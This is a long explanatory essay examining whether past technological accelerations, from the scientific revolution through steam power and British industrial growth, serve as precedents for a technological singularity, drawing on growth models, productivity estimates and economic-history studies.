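# Past accelerations of technology, from the scientific revolution to the atomic bomb, as precedents for a technological singularity

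## What a technological singularity is and what would count as a precedent

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology changes so fast or so deeply that people living before it cannot foresee life after it. The term goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958 that von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human history. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the term in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030, and the human era to end shortly afterwards.

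Arguments for and against a technological singularity draw on the history of steam, electric power, industrial war and the atomic bomb. Whether any of these is a precedent depends on what "singularity" means, and writers have used the word in quite different ways. Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Three ideas matter most for a comparison with history: growth that becomes infinite at a finite date, a horizon past which prediction fails, and a break in the way people live.

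### Infinity, horizon and break

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a sensible answer, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. Some equations for population or knowledge do this at a specific date; the one that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960 gave an infinite population in November 2026. Almost nobody takes the infinity literally. Vinge (2005) explained in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* that the mathematical analogy requires only the loss of some regularity, not an infinity. Sandberg compares these growth equations to the equations of gravity, which also give infinite values in places. Physicists take those infinities to show where the theory stops applying, and an infinity in a growth equation likewise suggests that something the equation leaves out will take over before that date.

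The prediction horizon is the claim that we cannot know what the world will be like after superhuman intelligence appears. Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers, who extrapolate for a living, had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future" because of this prospect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, stated the strong form of the argument in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007): to know where a chess computer will move, you must play chess as well as it does, so nobody can predict what a mind smarter than all of us will do. Vinge was willing to give a range of years for the event, but he thought the world afterwards was unknowable.

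A singularity can also mean a break in the way people live, which requires neither infinite growth nor a limit on prediction. In a 2005 definition quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil describes a period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. The economist Robin Hanson uses the word similarly in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, for "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", and applies it to the past, calling the Industrial Revolution an event "worthy of the name".

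These ideas can conflict. If technology follows curves so smooth that people can date inventions decades ahead, and the curves continue through the arrival of superhuman minds, then there is no horizon beyond which the future is unpredictable. Yudkowsky made this point against people who blend the ideas together, and it applies equally to past episodes. If an invention arrived when an existing trend would have led people to expect it, that is evidence for smooth acceleration and, to the same extent, against a horizon.

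So an episode can be a good precedent for one idea of a singularity and a poor one for another. On Hanson's figures, world output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past 7,000 years, but with the Industrial Revolution the doubling time fell to about 15 years within a few centuries. That is a very large break, but it is not a precedent for a growth rate that climbs to infinity, because the new doubling time then held roughly steady. No episode can be a full precedent for infinite growth, since nobody has ever measured an infinite quantity. The most history can offer is a long period in which the percentage growth rate kept rising along with the level of output.

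Sandberg thinks that historical data on the rate of change can probably neither support nor refute the horizon. This seems right, because output figures contain no record of what anyone expected. Forecasts, speeches and letters can show that people failed to foresee a change, though this is weaker than showing that nobody could have foreseen it. Vinge would have objected to treating inventions such as the steam engine or the atomic bomb as precedents at all. He called superhuman intelligence the essence of the matter and thought that ordinary progress, however fast, would lead only to "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In his 2005 talk he listed printing, agriculture and fire as possible comparisons, but suggested that the closest might be the rise of humankind among the animals.

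A break in life need not involve any acceleration of technology. Sandberg describes a case in which machine intelligence improves at a constant pace. It is hardly noticed while it is far below the human level, but then it passes through the narrow human range and everything seems to happen at once. The same could happen with engines. Suppose the work of an engine costs 150 and falls by 2 per cent a year, while the same work done by horses costs 100. After about 20 years the engine becomes cheaper, and owners begin to sell their horses. The stable hands lose their trade in a few years, even though the engine's cost is still falling at the same 2 per cent a year.

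### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same time. If output doubles every 100 years, it is twice its starting level after one century, four times after two and 1,024 times after ten. Output becomes enormous but never infinite, and no date on the curve is special, because each century is the previous one scaled up.

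In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as output rises. In the simplest case the rate is proportional to output, so each time output doubles, the rate doubles too and the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the following ones take 50, 25, 12.5 and so on. The sum of these times approaches 200 years but never exceeds it, so output doubles infinitely many times within two centuries and goes to infinity as year 200 approaches. After t years, output is 200/(200 − t) times its starting level.

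| Year | Exponential: level | Hyperbolic: level | Hyperbolic: growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 0.67% |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 1% |
| 150 | 2.83 | 4 | 2% |
| 175 | 3.36 | 8 | 4% |
| 187.5 | 3.67 | 16 | 8% |
| 200 | 4 | infinite | infinite |

For the first 100 years, the two curves stay within about 6 per cent of each other. Estimates of output in distant centuries have larger errors than that, so someone in year 100 with only the historical figures could not tell which curve output was following.

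In Sandberg's general rule, the level of knowledge X grows at the speed gXᵠ, where g is a constant. If φ is 1, growth is exponential. If φ is larger than 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date (the table has φ = 2). If φ is smaller than 1, the percentage growth rate falls as X rises. The date depends heavily on how far φ exceeds 1. With φ = 1.1, each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the one before, so if the first takes 100 years, X becomes infinite after roughly 1,500 years, compared with 200 years when φ = 2.

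Some growth theorists exclude exponents above 1 from the outset because they imply infinite knowledge in finite time, which is impossible. Sandberg objects that a model can describe growth well up to the present and for some way beyond, even if it must eventually fail. This objection is sound, but a good fit to the past does not tell us how long before the date when it predicts infinite knowledge the model will fail.

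Economists have usually treated exponential growth as the normal case because output per head in industrialised countries has grown at a roughly constant rate for two centuries, averaged over long periods, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) note in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. They also describe three ways growth could depart from this pattern. The growth rate could rise once and stay at its new level, as it did in the Industrial Revolution, when world growth went from almost zero to over 2 per cent a year. It could keep rising without limit, but without output ever becoming infinite. Or it could rise fast enough for output to become infinite by a certain date. These three cases look much alike while the growth rate is still rising.

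### Output, productivity and general-purpose technologies

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. It is a natural yardstick for technical change, but it can rise for a rather dull reason, which is that each worker has more equipment of the same old kind. Growth accounting tries to separate the two by splitting output growth into the shares due to capital, to labour and to a remainder:

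output growth = capital share × capital growth + labour share × labour growth + TFP growth

Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that does not come from more labour, capital or land. Suppose owners of capital receive 40 per cent of a country's income and workers 60 per cent. In one year, capital grows by 3 per cent, labour by 1 per cent and output by 3 per cent. Capital then accounts for 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 percentage points of output growth and labour for 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points, which leaves 1.2 points for TFP. Labour productivity has grown by about 2 per cent (3 minus 1), of which 0.8 points come from extra capital per worker and 1.2 from TFP. For a farming economy, the calculation would also include land, with its own share of income.

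The income shares serve as weights because of two assumptions, both made in Trammell and Korinek's baseline model. The first is that competition makes firms pay for each input what one more unit of it adds to output. The second is that doubling all the inputs doubles the output. Then wages and capital income add up to total output, and capital's share of income equals the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 per cent. Where monopoly is common, the weights are somewhat inaccurate.

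Total factor productivity is also a remainder, so every error in the other figures ends up in it. It leaves out part of technology's effect, because a new steam engine counts as capital and some of the growth it makes possible appears in the capital term. A low figure for total factor productivity therefore does not prove that the inventions of the time were unimportant.

Most inventions barely change national output. As Hanson explains in IEEE Spectrum, an economy has so many interdependent parts that even a spectacular gain in one does little for the whole. If an industry takes 5 per cent of all spending and an invention makes its product free, the country makes a one-time gain of about 5 per cent, which is less than two years of growth at 3 per cent. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) make a related argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, that growth may be held back by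 whatever is essential yet hard to improve. Hanson found that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, despite enormous technical change, and that no single technology produced an acceleration discernible in the figures.

A general-purpose technology, such as steam or electricity, may escape this limit. It keeps improving, spreads to many uses and prompts further inventions. Once it has spread widely enough, it can raise productivity in most industries, rather than in just one as an ordinary invention does.

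### Four questions for each episode

How fast was the change, how large was it, did anyone foresee it, and did the acceleration continue afterwards?

Output that doubles in 50 years is a sharp acceleration if it used to double every 900 years, but a slowdown if it used to double every 15. Hanson therefore compares the length of each transition with the previous doubling time. He finds that the shift to industry took a few centuries, well under the 900 years that farming societies had needed to double their output once.

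A discontinuity is a jump in some measure of technology equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. A sudden doubling equals 35 years of progress if the quantity had been rising by 2 per cent a year, and almost 700 years if it had been rising by 0.1 per cent. A modest improvement in a slow-moving field can therefore be a larger discontinuity than a great improvement in a fast-moving one, so it is useful to consider the absolute size of the jump too.

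People may expect an invention and still be quite wrong about its consequences. The consequences matter more for a prediction horizon. Someone who correctly predicted a new machine, but then described the old society with the machine added to it, has not seen past the horizon.

An acceleration is a step if the growth rate rises and then settles. If each doubling keeps taking less time than the last, hyperbolic growth becomes more plausible. Growth may also slow down. Sandberg includes models in which knowledge follows a logistic curve, which is almost exponential at first and flattens as it approaches a ceiling. In those models, the "singularity" is only the moment of fastest change.

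The answers to all four depend on what one measures. When a new explosive is first tested successfully, the record for energy per kilogram jumps that day, because it depends only on the best explosive in existence. The explosive power of a whole arsenal grows as quickly as factories can fill it. Deaths depend on whether anybody uses the weapon, and against whom, so they can soar in a war that armies fight with older weapons and fall after a much more powerful one appears. National output may not change noticeably. With engines, too, the power of the best machine can increase sharply decades before the total power in use has grown enough to affect output.

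The choice of place and period matters as much. Trammell and Korinek show two charts of output per head, both on a scale where steady growth gives a straight line. The chart for the United States since 1820 is close to straight, which suggests that growth is constant. The one for the world since 1500 bends upwards, which suggests that growth accelerates, but the bend is partly due to countries beginning to industrialise at different times.

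Lists of great inventions are often used in place of statistics, but they are worse evidence of acceleration. Sandberg points out that we know more about recent times and find recent events more dramatic, so milestones cluster near the present whether or not progress has sped up. Even the same list can support different conclusions. The physicist Theodore Modis collected turning points in evolution and history and found that a logistic curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of fundamental change was doubling every decade.

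## Science and productivity before the steam engine, 1540–1760

Historians use "the scientific revolution" for the changes in European astronomy, mechanics and anatomy between 1543, when Nicolaus Copernicus put the sun at the centre of the planets, and 1687, when Isaac Newton explained the motion of planets and falling bodies by the same laws. The historian Herbert Butterfield thought it was a sharp break. In *The Origins of Modern Science* (1949), he ranked it above everything since the rise of Christianity and called the Renaissance and the Reformation mere episodes by comparison.

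Steven Shapin, a historian and sociologist of science, began *The Scientific Revolution* (1996) with the sentence "There was no such thing as the Scientific Revolution." He argued that natural philosophers of the period did many different things, agreed on no single method and took much from the Middle Ages. In his view, later historians grouped this varied work into a single event and named it the Scientific Revolution.

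Shapin's argument is about whether the changes were unified, but even unconnected changes can add up to faster progress. Butterfield's is about how deep the changes went. Neither argument measures how fast knowledge was growing, which requires counting something, starting well before 1543.

### Counting scientific papers

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price counted journals and papers in the 1950s and early 1960s. He concluded that science had grown exponentially since the first journals appeared in 1665, doubling about every 15 years. If he was right, the growth rate did not rise after Newton's time. Price also noted that when anything doubles that quickly, most of it is always recent, so a scientist in 1750 could have said as truthfully as one in 1960 that most scientists who had ever lived were still alive. The impression that science has only just taken off is therefore poor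 evidence of a recent acceleration.

Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, fitted growth curves to four large databases of publications. A single exponential curve gave growth of 4.10 per cent a year, which doubles the total every 17.3 years. The fit was much better when they let the growth rate change at dates estimated from the data.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
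|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| After 1952 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

Growth roughly doubled in the nineteenth century, then fell, then recovered without quite reaching its earlier peak. That isn't hyperbolic growth.

The figure for 1675–1809 is the least secure. Only one of the databases reaches back to the 1660s, and the researchers used statistical estimates for the years missing from the others. They also measured the running total of papers, which inflates growth near the start. If scientists had published exactly 100 papers every year from 1665, the total would have grown by 10 per cent in 1675 but only 1 per cent in 1765. Some of the results are also odd. In the physical and technical sciences, growth jumps from 3.29 per cent a year before 1793 to 22.78 per cent between 1793 and 1810, and Bornmann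 and colleagues leave the reason to future research. A change in what the databases cover seems to me a more likely cause than a surge of research during the wars with France.

In an earlier paper also called *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann and Mutz (2014) instead measured growth by counting the older works that modern papers cite. They found growth of less than 1 per cent a year until the middle of the eighteenth century, with the rate tripling in each of two later phases. This looks much more like runaway acceleration. However, the method misses every work that is no longer cited, and old papers are forgotten more than new ones. It therefore understates the early literature and overstates later growth.

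Both counts start in the middle of the scientific revolution, so they cannot show whether it was an acceleration. There were no scientific journals in 1500, so there is no earlier rate to compare with. A count of papers also does not measure how much anyone learned from them.

### Productivity in England from 1250

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates total factor productivity in England from 1250 to 1870, mainly using wages and population, which are among the best-measured series over such a long period.

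Wages alone are a misleading measure of productivity, because they also rose and fell with plague. When land is fixed and workers are few, each worker produces more and can earn more. Between 1300 and 1450 plagues halved the English population, and real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose substantially. By 1600 the population had recovered and wages had fallen again. In 1630 England had almost exactly the same real wages and population as in 1300. If productivity had grown in between, the same number of workers would have earned more in 1630. After that, wages and population began to rise together.

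In its simplest form, the method uses one equation:

log real wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

Here α measures how strongly extra workers push wages down. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated α = 0.70 from the Black Death of 1348, which changed the population for reasons unrelated to wages. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their old level. With this value, halving the population multiplies wages by about 1.6 if productivity stays the same. After correcting for population and smoothing out short-lived fluctuations, they count any remaining change in wages as a change in productivity.

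They then let average productivity growth change twice. They fixed one change at 1810, to represent the Industrial Revolution, and used the data to estimate the date of the other, between 1550 and 1800. The most likely date was 1600, but this is uncertain. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that the change came before 1640 is 59 per cent, and the probability that it came before 1680 is 73 per cent.

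The growth rates depend a good deal on what the model includes.

| Productivity growth per decade | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, and land mattering less after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version. Before coal, nearly all energy came from land, as food for people, feed for animals or firewood. Coal made output less dependent on land. In their estimates, 1 per cent more land raised output by 0.54 per cent before 1760 but by only 0.29 per cent in 1860. They infer this fall from land rents, which rose only modestly while labour and capital grew very rapidly. If land matters less, a growing population pushes wages down less, and it takes less productivity growth to explain why wages rose after 1800.

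English productivity was already growing when the Industrial Revolution began. At 2 per cent a decade, it would have risen by about half between 1600 and 1800, before most of the machines associated with industry had spread. On the preferred figures, industrialisation then made this growth two and a half times as fast.

I don't think this rules out an industrial break. The drop from 19 to 5 per cent in the table comes largely from counting the escape from land as "structural change" instead of "productivity", and steam power was a large part of that escape. Bouscasse and colleagues say the choice depends on how detailed a model one uses. The larger number is at least as relevant to whether technology broke through an old limit. The study also can't show how sudden the change around 1810 was, because it imposes the date, and three rising averages could come from two steps or from a smooth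 curve.

Other estimates for the earlier centuries differ. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues found slow but steady growth in British output per person from 1270. In Gregory Clark's series, productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, but Bouscasse and colleagues find that it almost doubled between 1500 and 1850. They attribute part of the difference to an error that created a false drop of about a fifth between 1540 and 1550 in the best-known version of Clark's series.

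In *Discussion of "When Did Growth Begin?"* (2023), the economist James Robinson asked whether it is anachronistic to assume competitive markets. The method depends on that assumption because it infers productivity from wages. If employers had always underpaid workers by the same percentage, the estimated growth rates would be unaffected, but if the underpayment gradually shrank, the change would look like productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues chose the wages of unskilled builders partly because that work was relatively voluntary, and they reply that any such change was probably slow and the error therefore small. But the growth they are measuring is slow too. If builders received 80 per cent of the value of their extra output in 1600 and all of it in 1800, that change alone would appear as a productivity gain of nearly 20 per cent, when the whole estimated gain is about 50 per cent.

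The productivity figures reflect trade, institutions and colonial exploitation as well as technology, so they can't be used to isolate what started growth around 1600. Bouscasse and colleagues list the Reformation, printing and expanding trade among the possible causes. Experimental science is an unlikely cause, at least of the start of growth, because the Royal Society of London was founded only in 1660.

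### From the vacuum to Newcomen's engine

The best case for science as a cause comes a century later, in the mines. Coal use in England and Wales rose twelvefold between 1560 and 1700. By then coal supplied half of all energy, according to figures from the historian E. A. Wrigley that Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce. Deeper mines filled with water, and owners needed a cheap way to pump it out.

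Pump makers already knew that suction would not lift water more than about 10 metres. In the 1640s Evangelista Torricelli, an Italian mathematician, explained why. He filled a glass tube with mercury and turned it upside down in a dish, and the mercury fell until it stood about 76 centimetres high, with an apparently empty space above it. The weight of the atmosphere on the mercury in the dish held the column up, and it could support only a limited weight of liquid. In the 1650s Otto von Guericke, the mayor of Magdeburg, built an air pump and showed how strong atmospheric pressure was. Teams of horses could not pull apart two metal hemispheres from which he had removed the air. He also used the atmosphere to drive a piston into an emptied cylinder against a crowd of men hauling on a rope. Robert Boyle in England, with Robert Hooke as his assistant, then used an improved pump to study air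 systematically.

Creating a vacuum with an air pump takes as much work as the vacuum gives back, so the pump is no use as an engine. Denis Papin, a French Protestant who had worked with Boyle, used steam to create the vacuum instead. In 1690 he described an engine that he built only as a model. Water boiling in a small cylinder raised a piston. When the steam cooled, it condensed and left a near-vacuum, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down.

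Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, built a working steam engine at a coal mine near Dudley in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The piston pulled down one end of a heavy beam, which raised the pump rods at the other end. The cylinder was about 21 inches across. At 15 pounds of air pressure per square inch, a perfect vacuum would have produced a force of about 5,000 pounds, but the real engine produced rather less. It made about 12 strokes a minute and delivered about five and a half horsepower.

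The physics behind Newcomen's engine was in print before he succeeded, but historians still disagree about how much of it he knew. David Wootton argued in *The Invention of Science* (2015) that Newcomen must have learned from Papin's publications, though there is no direct proof. Hooke's papers do not support an old story that he advised Newcomen by letter. An account by Mårten Triewald, a Swedish engineer who had worked on Newcomen engines, suggests that Newcomen relied less on theory. Triewald reported that the crucial jet of cold water was discovered by accident, when a flaw in the solder let water into the cylinder and the piston crashed down with unexpected force. No theory of heat existed from which Newcomen could have calculated how much fuel an engine ought to burn.

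I think somebody had to discover that air has weight before anybody would try to build an engine driven by it, but that this discovery hardly helped with the valves, seals and boiler. Nearly 70 years passed between Torricelli's tube and the Dudley engine, and James Watt's much more economical engine came half a century after that.

Koschnick (2025), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, tested the economic historian Joel Mokyr's theory that modern growth began when knowledge of how nature works and knowledge of how to make things started to improve each other. Koschnick used a language model trained on historical text to score about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800 for how innovative they were and how much they drew on other fields. In the early seventeenth century, technical works that drew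 more on science were no more innovative than others, and sometimes less, and the same was true of scientific works that drew more on technical knowledge. The relationship turned positive around 1740. Poetry, drama and other unrelated subjects showed no such change.

This supports the historians who think science mattered to the Industrial Revolution, though it is also compatible with the view that the science of the time was too undeveloped to help directly. Much of the benefit may have come through habits such as precise measurement, which in Koschnick's results made it easier for technical writers to use scientific knowledge. The evidence consists of associations between texts, so it can't establish that science caused the inventions. By this dating, Newcomen was almost 30 years early.

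### Whether people thought change was speeding up

Growth of 2 per cent a decade comes to about 8 per cent over a working life of 40 years. A bad harvest could hide that, and probably few people noticed it.

Francis Bacon, the English statesman and philosopher, wrote in *Novum Organum* (1620) that printing, gunpowder and the compass had changed the world more than any empire had. But he thought that natural philosophy had hardly moved since the Greeks, and he proposed organised experiment as the remedy. He expected that, given a complete enough collection of facts, the investigation of nature could be finished in only a few years.

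The idea of an open-ended future came later. According to a review in The Nation (2026), the word "revolution" once meant a return to the starting point, and it came to mean a departure from the past when thinkers such as the Marquis de Condorcet introduced the idea of historical progress. Condorcet, a French mathematician, wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* in 1793–94 while hiding from arrest. He argued that human improvement had no fixed end, but he did not claim to know whether the average length of life, for instance, would rise forever towards a ceiling or eventually pass any given number. Neither case requires growth to become infinite at a finite date.

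*Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress* (Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. It found that the languages of science and religion began to separate in the mid-eighteenth century. Works that used industrial language also became more progress-oriented during that century, especially those that combined the language of science with that of political economy.

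The dates are not very firm. In a working paper based on 173,031 works, Almelhem and colleagues (2024) had put the separation of science and religion in the late seventeenth century. They used a program to sort words into 60 topics according to which words tend to occur in the same volume, then grouped the topics under science, religion and political economy. They scored belief in progress by counting words from a list based on dictionaries and thesauruses, and industrial language by counting terms from the indexes of machinery handbooks of 1877–1903. Works of pure science were roughly neutral about progress.

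A vocabulary taken from Victorian handbooks will miss some of what a millwright of 1650 wrote about his trade, so part of the rise in industrial language may only be a change in wording. The works surviving in libraries are also not a fair sample of what people read. More important here, an author who expected improvement to continue at its old pace could score as highly for belief in progress as one who thought the pace was rising.

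## Steam power and British economic growth, 1760–1910

In 1760, almost half a century after Thomas Newcomen built his first engine, steam supplied about 5,000 horsepower in Britain and water wheels supplied 70,000. Steam caught up with water only around 1830, and it added most to economic growth between 1850 and 1870. It took this long mainly because early engines burned so much coal that most mill owners were better off without one.

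### From Newcomen's engine to high pressure

Newcomen's engine wasted coal because it heated and cooled the same cylinder on every stroke. The jet of cold water that condensed the steam also chilled the iron, so much of the next charge of steam condensed on the cold walls. James Watt, an instrument maker in Glasgow, patented a remedy in 1769. He connected the cylinder through a valve to a second vessel, the separate condenser, which he kept cold. When the valve opened, steam rushed into the condenser and turned to water there. This left a near-vacuum on one side of the piston while the cylinder stayed hot.

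Watt's engines still used steam at about atmospheric pressure, so they could push with at most 15 pounds per square inch. Steam at higher pressure pushes harder, so a smaller engine can do the same work. High-pressure steam also does more work per pound, because a valve can shut off the supply partway through the stroke and let the trapped steam keep pushing as it expands.

Boilers limited the use of high-pressure steam engines. Makers riveted them together from small iron plates and sealed the leaks with oatmeal or dung, and failures sometimes killed people. Arthur Woolf pioneered high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century at the tin mines of Cornwall, where coal was very expensive. According to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003), these engines made economic sense in textile mills only after a better boiler, the Lancashire boiler, was invented in the early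 1840s. After 1850 the new theory of heat explained why high pressure saved fuel. The highest pressure in textile mills rose from 60 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 200 in 1900.

| Engine | Coal per horsepower per hour | Share of the coal's energy turned into work |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen, before Watt | 30 lb | 0.7% |
| Watt | 12.5 lb | 1.6% |
| High pressure, mid-19th century | 5 lb | 4% |
| Very high pressure, early 20th century | 2 lb | 10% |

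The economic historian Nicholas Crafts gives the coal figures in pounds per horsepower per year, but they must be per hour. A one-horsepower engine running for 3,000 hours a year does about 8,000 megajoules of work, 20 times the energy in thirty pounds of coal, which is about 400 megajoules. The percentages in the last column are based on the work the engine does in one hour, 2.7 megajoules.

### Why water wheels lasted

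The historian John Kanefsky made the fullest count of the power that British industry used.

| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Wind horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 15,000 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 20,000 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 10,000 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 5,000 |

Water power more than doubled during the classic decades of the Industrial Revolution. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) explains why mill owners preferred it. Per horsepower, a water wheel cost about a quarter as much to install as a steam engine, and it needed no fuel. Users of Watt's engine also paid heavy annual royalties to him and his partner, Matthew Boulton. Iron wheels lasted for decades, and engineers were making them much more efficient. Steam engines ran too unevenly to drive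 spinning machines until Watt added a governor in 1788. In 1800, steam spun at most a quarter of Lancashire's cotton. More mills turned to steam once engines had improved and other users had taken most of the good river sites.

Steam power cost a benchmark textile mill near Manchester about £20 per horsepower a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost then fell to £13 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farming and most services used hardly any.

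The table shows no sudden takeoff in steam power. The total doubled about every 14 years from 1760 to 1830, every 11 years until 1870, and every 17 years after that. These rates are rough, partly because engineers changed how they measured horsepower in the middle of the nineteenth century. Because the total started at only 5,000 horsepower, it could double five times and still be small relative to the national economy.

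### What steam added to growth

Crafts used growth accounting to estimate how much steam raised labour productivity. He counted the gains from having more steam power per worker and from steam power becoming cheaper to produce.

Between 1870 and 1910, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year, and the owners of steam engines received about 2.2 per cent of national income. Multiplying the two shows that the added horsepower per worker contributed 0.09 percentage points a year to growth.

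To find the second, Crafts asked how much more Britain would have paid for its steam power in 1910 at the costs of 1870:

1. In the prices of 1900, one horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, a saving of £3.9.
2. British engines supplied 9.659 million horsepower at the end of the period, so the total saving was about £37.7 million a year.
3. This was 1.84 per cent of GDP. Spread over 40 years, it comes to about 0.05 per cent a year.

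The two parts add up to 0.14 per cent a year. The saving in step 2 is an upper limit, because at £7.9 many owners would have run fewer engines. With Crafts's figure of 1.668 million horsepower in use in 1870, the saving would be only £6.5 million.

Railways depended entirely on steam engines at first, so Crafts added them to the account. The first major line opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830. By the early 1850s, companies had opened about 7,000 miles of track, and in 1855 the capital invested in railways equalled 30 per cent of a year's GDP.

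| Addition to labour productivity growth, % a year | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam power raised British output per worker by a little over a fifth between 1760 and 1910, but only by about 1 per cent before 1830. Its contribution to growth peaked in 1850–70, mainly because of railways. The contribution from factory engines rose in each period, including the last.

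Crafts puts the delay between Watt's engine and its largest effect at about 80 years, but the abstract of the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), gives about 100. Counting from Newcomen's first engine, the delay was roughly 140 to 160 years.

*Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2002) explains that growth accounting credits a new technology with everything its capital earned. But if nobody had built railways, investors would have put at least some of their money into something else. Counting only the fall in costs reduces the total for 1830–50 from 0.20 to 0.04 per cent a year, and the total for 1850–70 from 0.38 to 0.20, but the peak still comes in the same period.

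Watt's contribution looks even smaller by this standard. The economic historian G. N. von Tunzelmann estimated that without Watt's improved engine, British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 per cent lower. This estimate compares Watt's engine with Newcomen's, not with having no steam power. Without steam pumps, flooded mines would have yielded less coal, and coal freed the economy from its dependence on land. Neither this estimate nor Crafts's account, which starts in 1760, measures the value of the first pumping engines.

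### The shrinking Industrial Revolution

Steam's small early contribution was easier to accept because economic historians had already lowered their estimates of overall British growth. In 1981 Charles Feinstein estimated that total factor productivity grew by 0.2 per cent a year before 1800 and by 1.3 per cent between 1801 and 1830, which would have been a sharp acceleration within one generation. In 1995 Crafts published estimates of 0.3 per cent for 1780–1831 and 0.75 per cent for 1831–73.

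Most of the difference comes from the estimates of output, not from those of capital or labour. Feinstein estimated that output grew by 2.7 per cent a year in 1801–30 because he relied on a 1962 study by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, which used an unsuitable price index to convert incomes into real output. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2019) uses a newer series, in which output grew by 1.62 per cent a year. Lowering output growth by 1.1 points lowers productivity growth by about as much, from Feinstein's 1.3 per cent to 0.19 per cent.

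Antràs and Voth reached a similar result with a different method in *Factor Prices and Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*. They added up the growth of real wages, profits and rents, each weighted by its share of income. If the same workers, machines and land all earn more in real terms, they must be producing more.

| Growth of total factor productivity, % a year | Late 18th century | Early 19th century | After 1830 |
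|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein (1981) | 0.2 (1761–1800) | 1.3 (1801–30) | 0.8 (1831–60) |
| Antràs and Voth | 0.1 (1770–1801) | 0.5 (1801–31) | 0.6 (1831–60) |
| Crafts (2019) | 0.27 (1780–1800) | 0.19 (1800–30) | 0.46 (1830–56) |

The fastest growth of the century came later still, at 1.34 per cent a year in 1856–73. The figure is this high partly because Crafts measured labour in hours, and working hours fell in those years. Older estimates that counted workers gave about 0.8 per cent.

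Labour productivity also grew slowly. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, finds that output per worker rose by only 15.9 per cent in the 50 years after 1770. This rise is more impressive given that the population was growing by 1.13 per cent a year, more than twice the rate the earlier economy could have sustained without falling wages. He estimates that in the earlier economy the extra people would have cut wages by about a quarter.

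For this reason, Crafts does not conclude that technology was unimportant. He calculated in 2002 that output per worker grew by 0.78 per cent a year in 1780–1860, nearly half a point faster than in 1700–80. He attributes 0.68 points of this growth to new technology, including the machines that embodied it. Six industries (cotton, wool, iron, canals, shipping and railways) supplied 0.46 points. On these figures, new technology can account for the whole acceleration, though most of its contribution came from a small part of the economy and little from steam.

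### Objections to the gradual account

The historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson thought this work had explained away a real transformation. In *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (Berg and Hudson, 1990), they first criticised the data. To combine industries into a national total, Crafts needed to know how many people worked in each, and the available figures came largely from burial records, which rarely gave the occupations of women and children. The researcher who compiled the figures warned that those for large groups such as industry or commerce could be wrong by as much as 60 per cent. The output series also left out food processing, metal wares, chemicals and engineering, among others. Small firms, where much of the growth may have happened, left few records.

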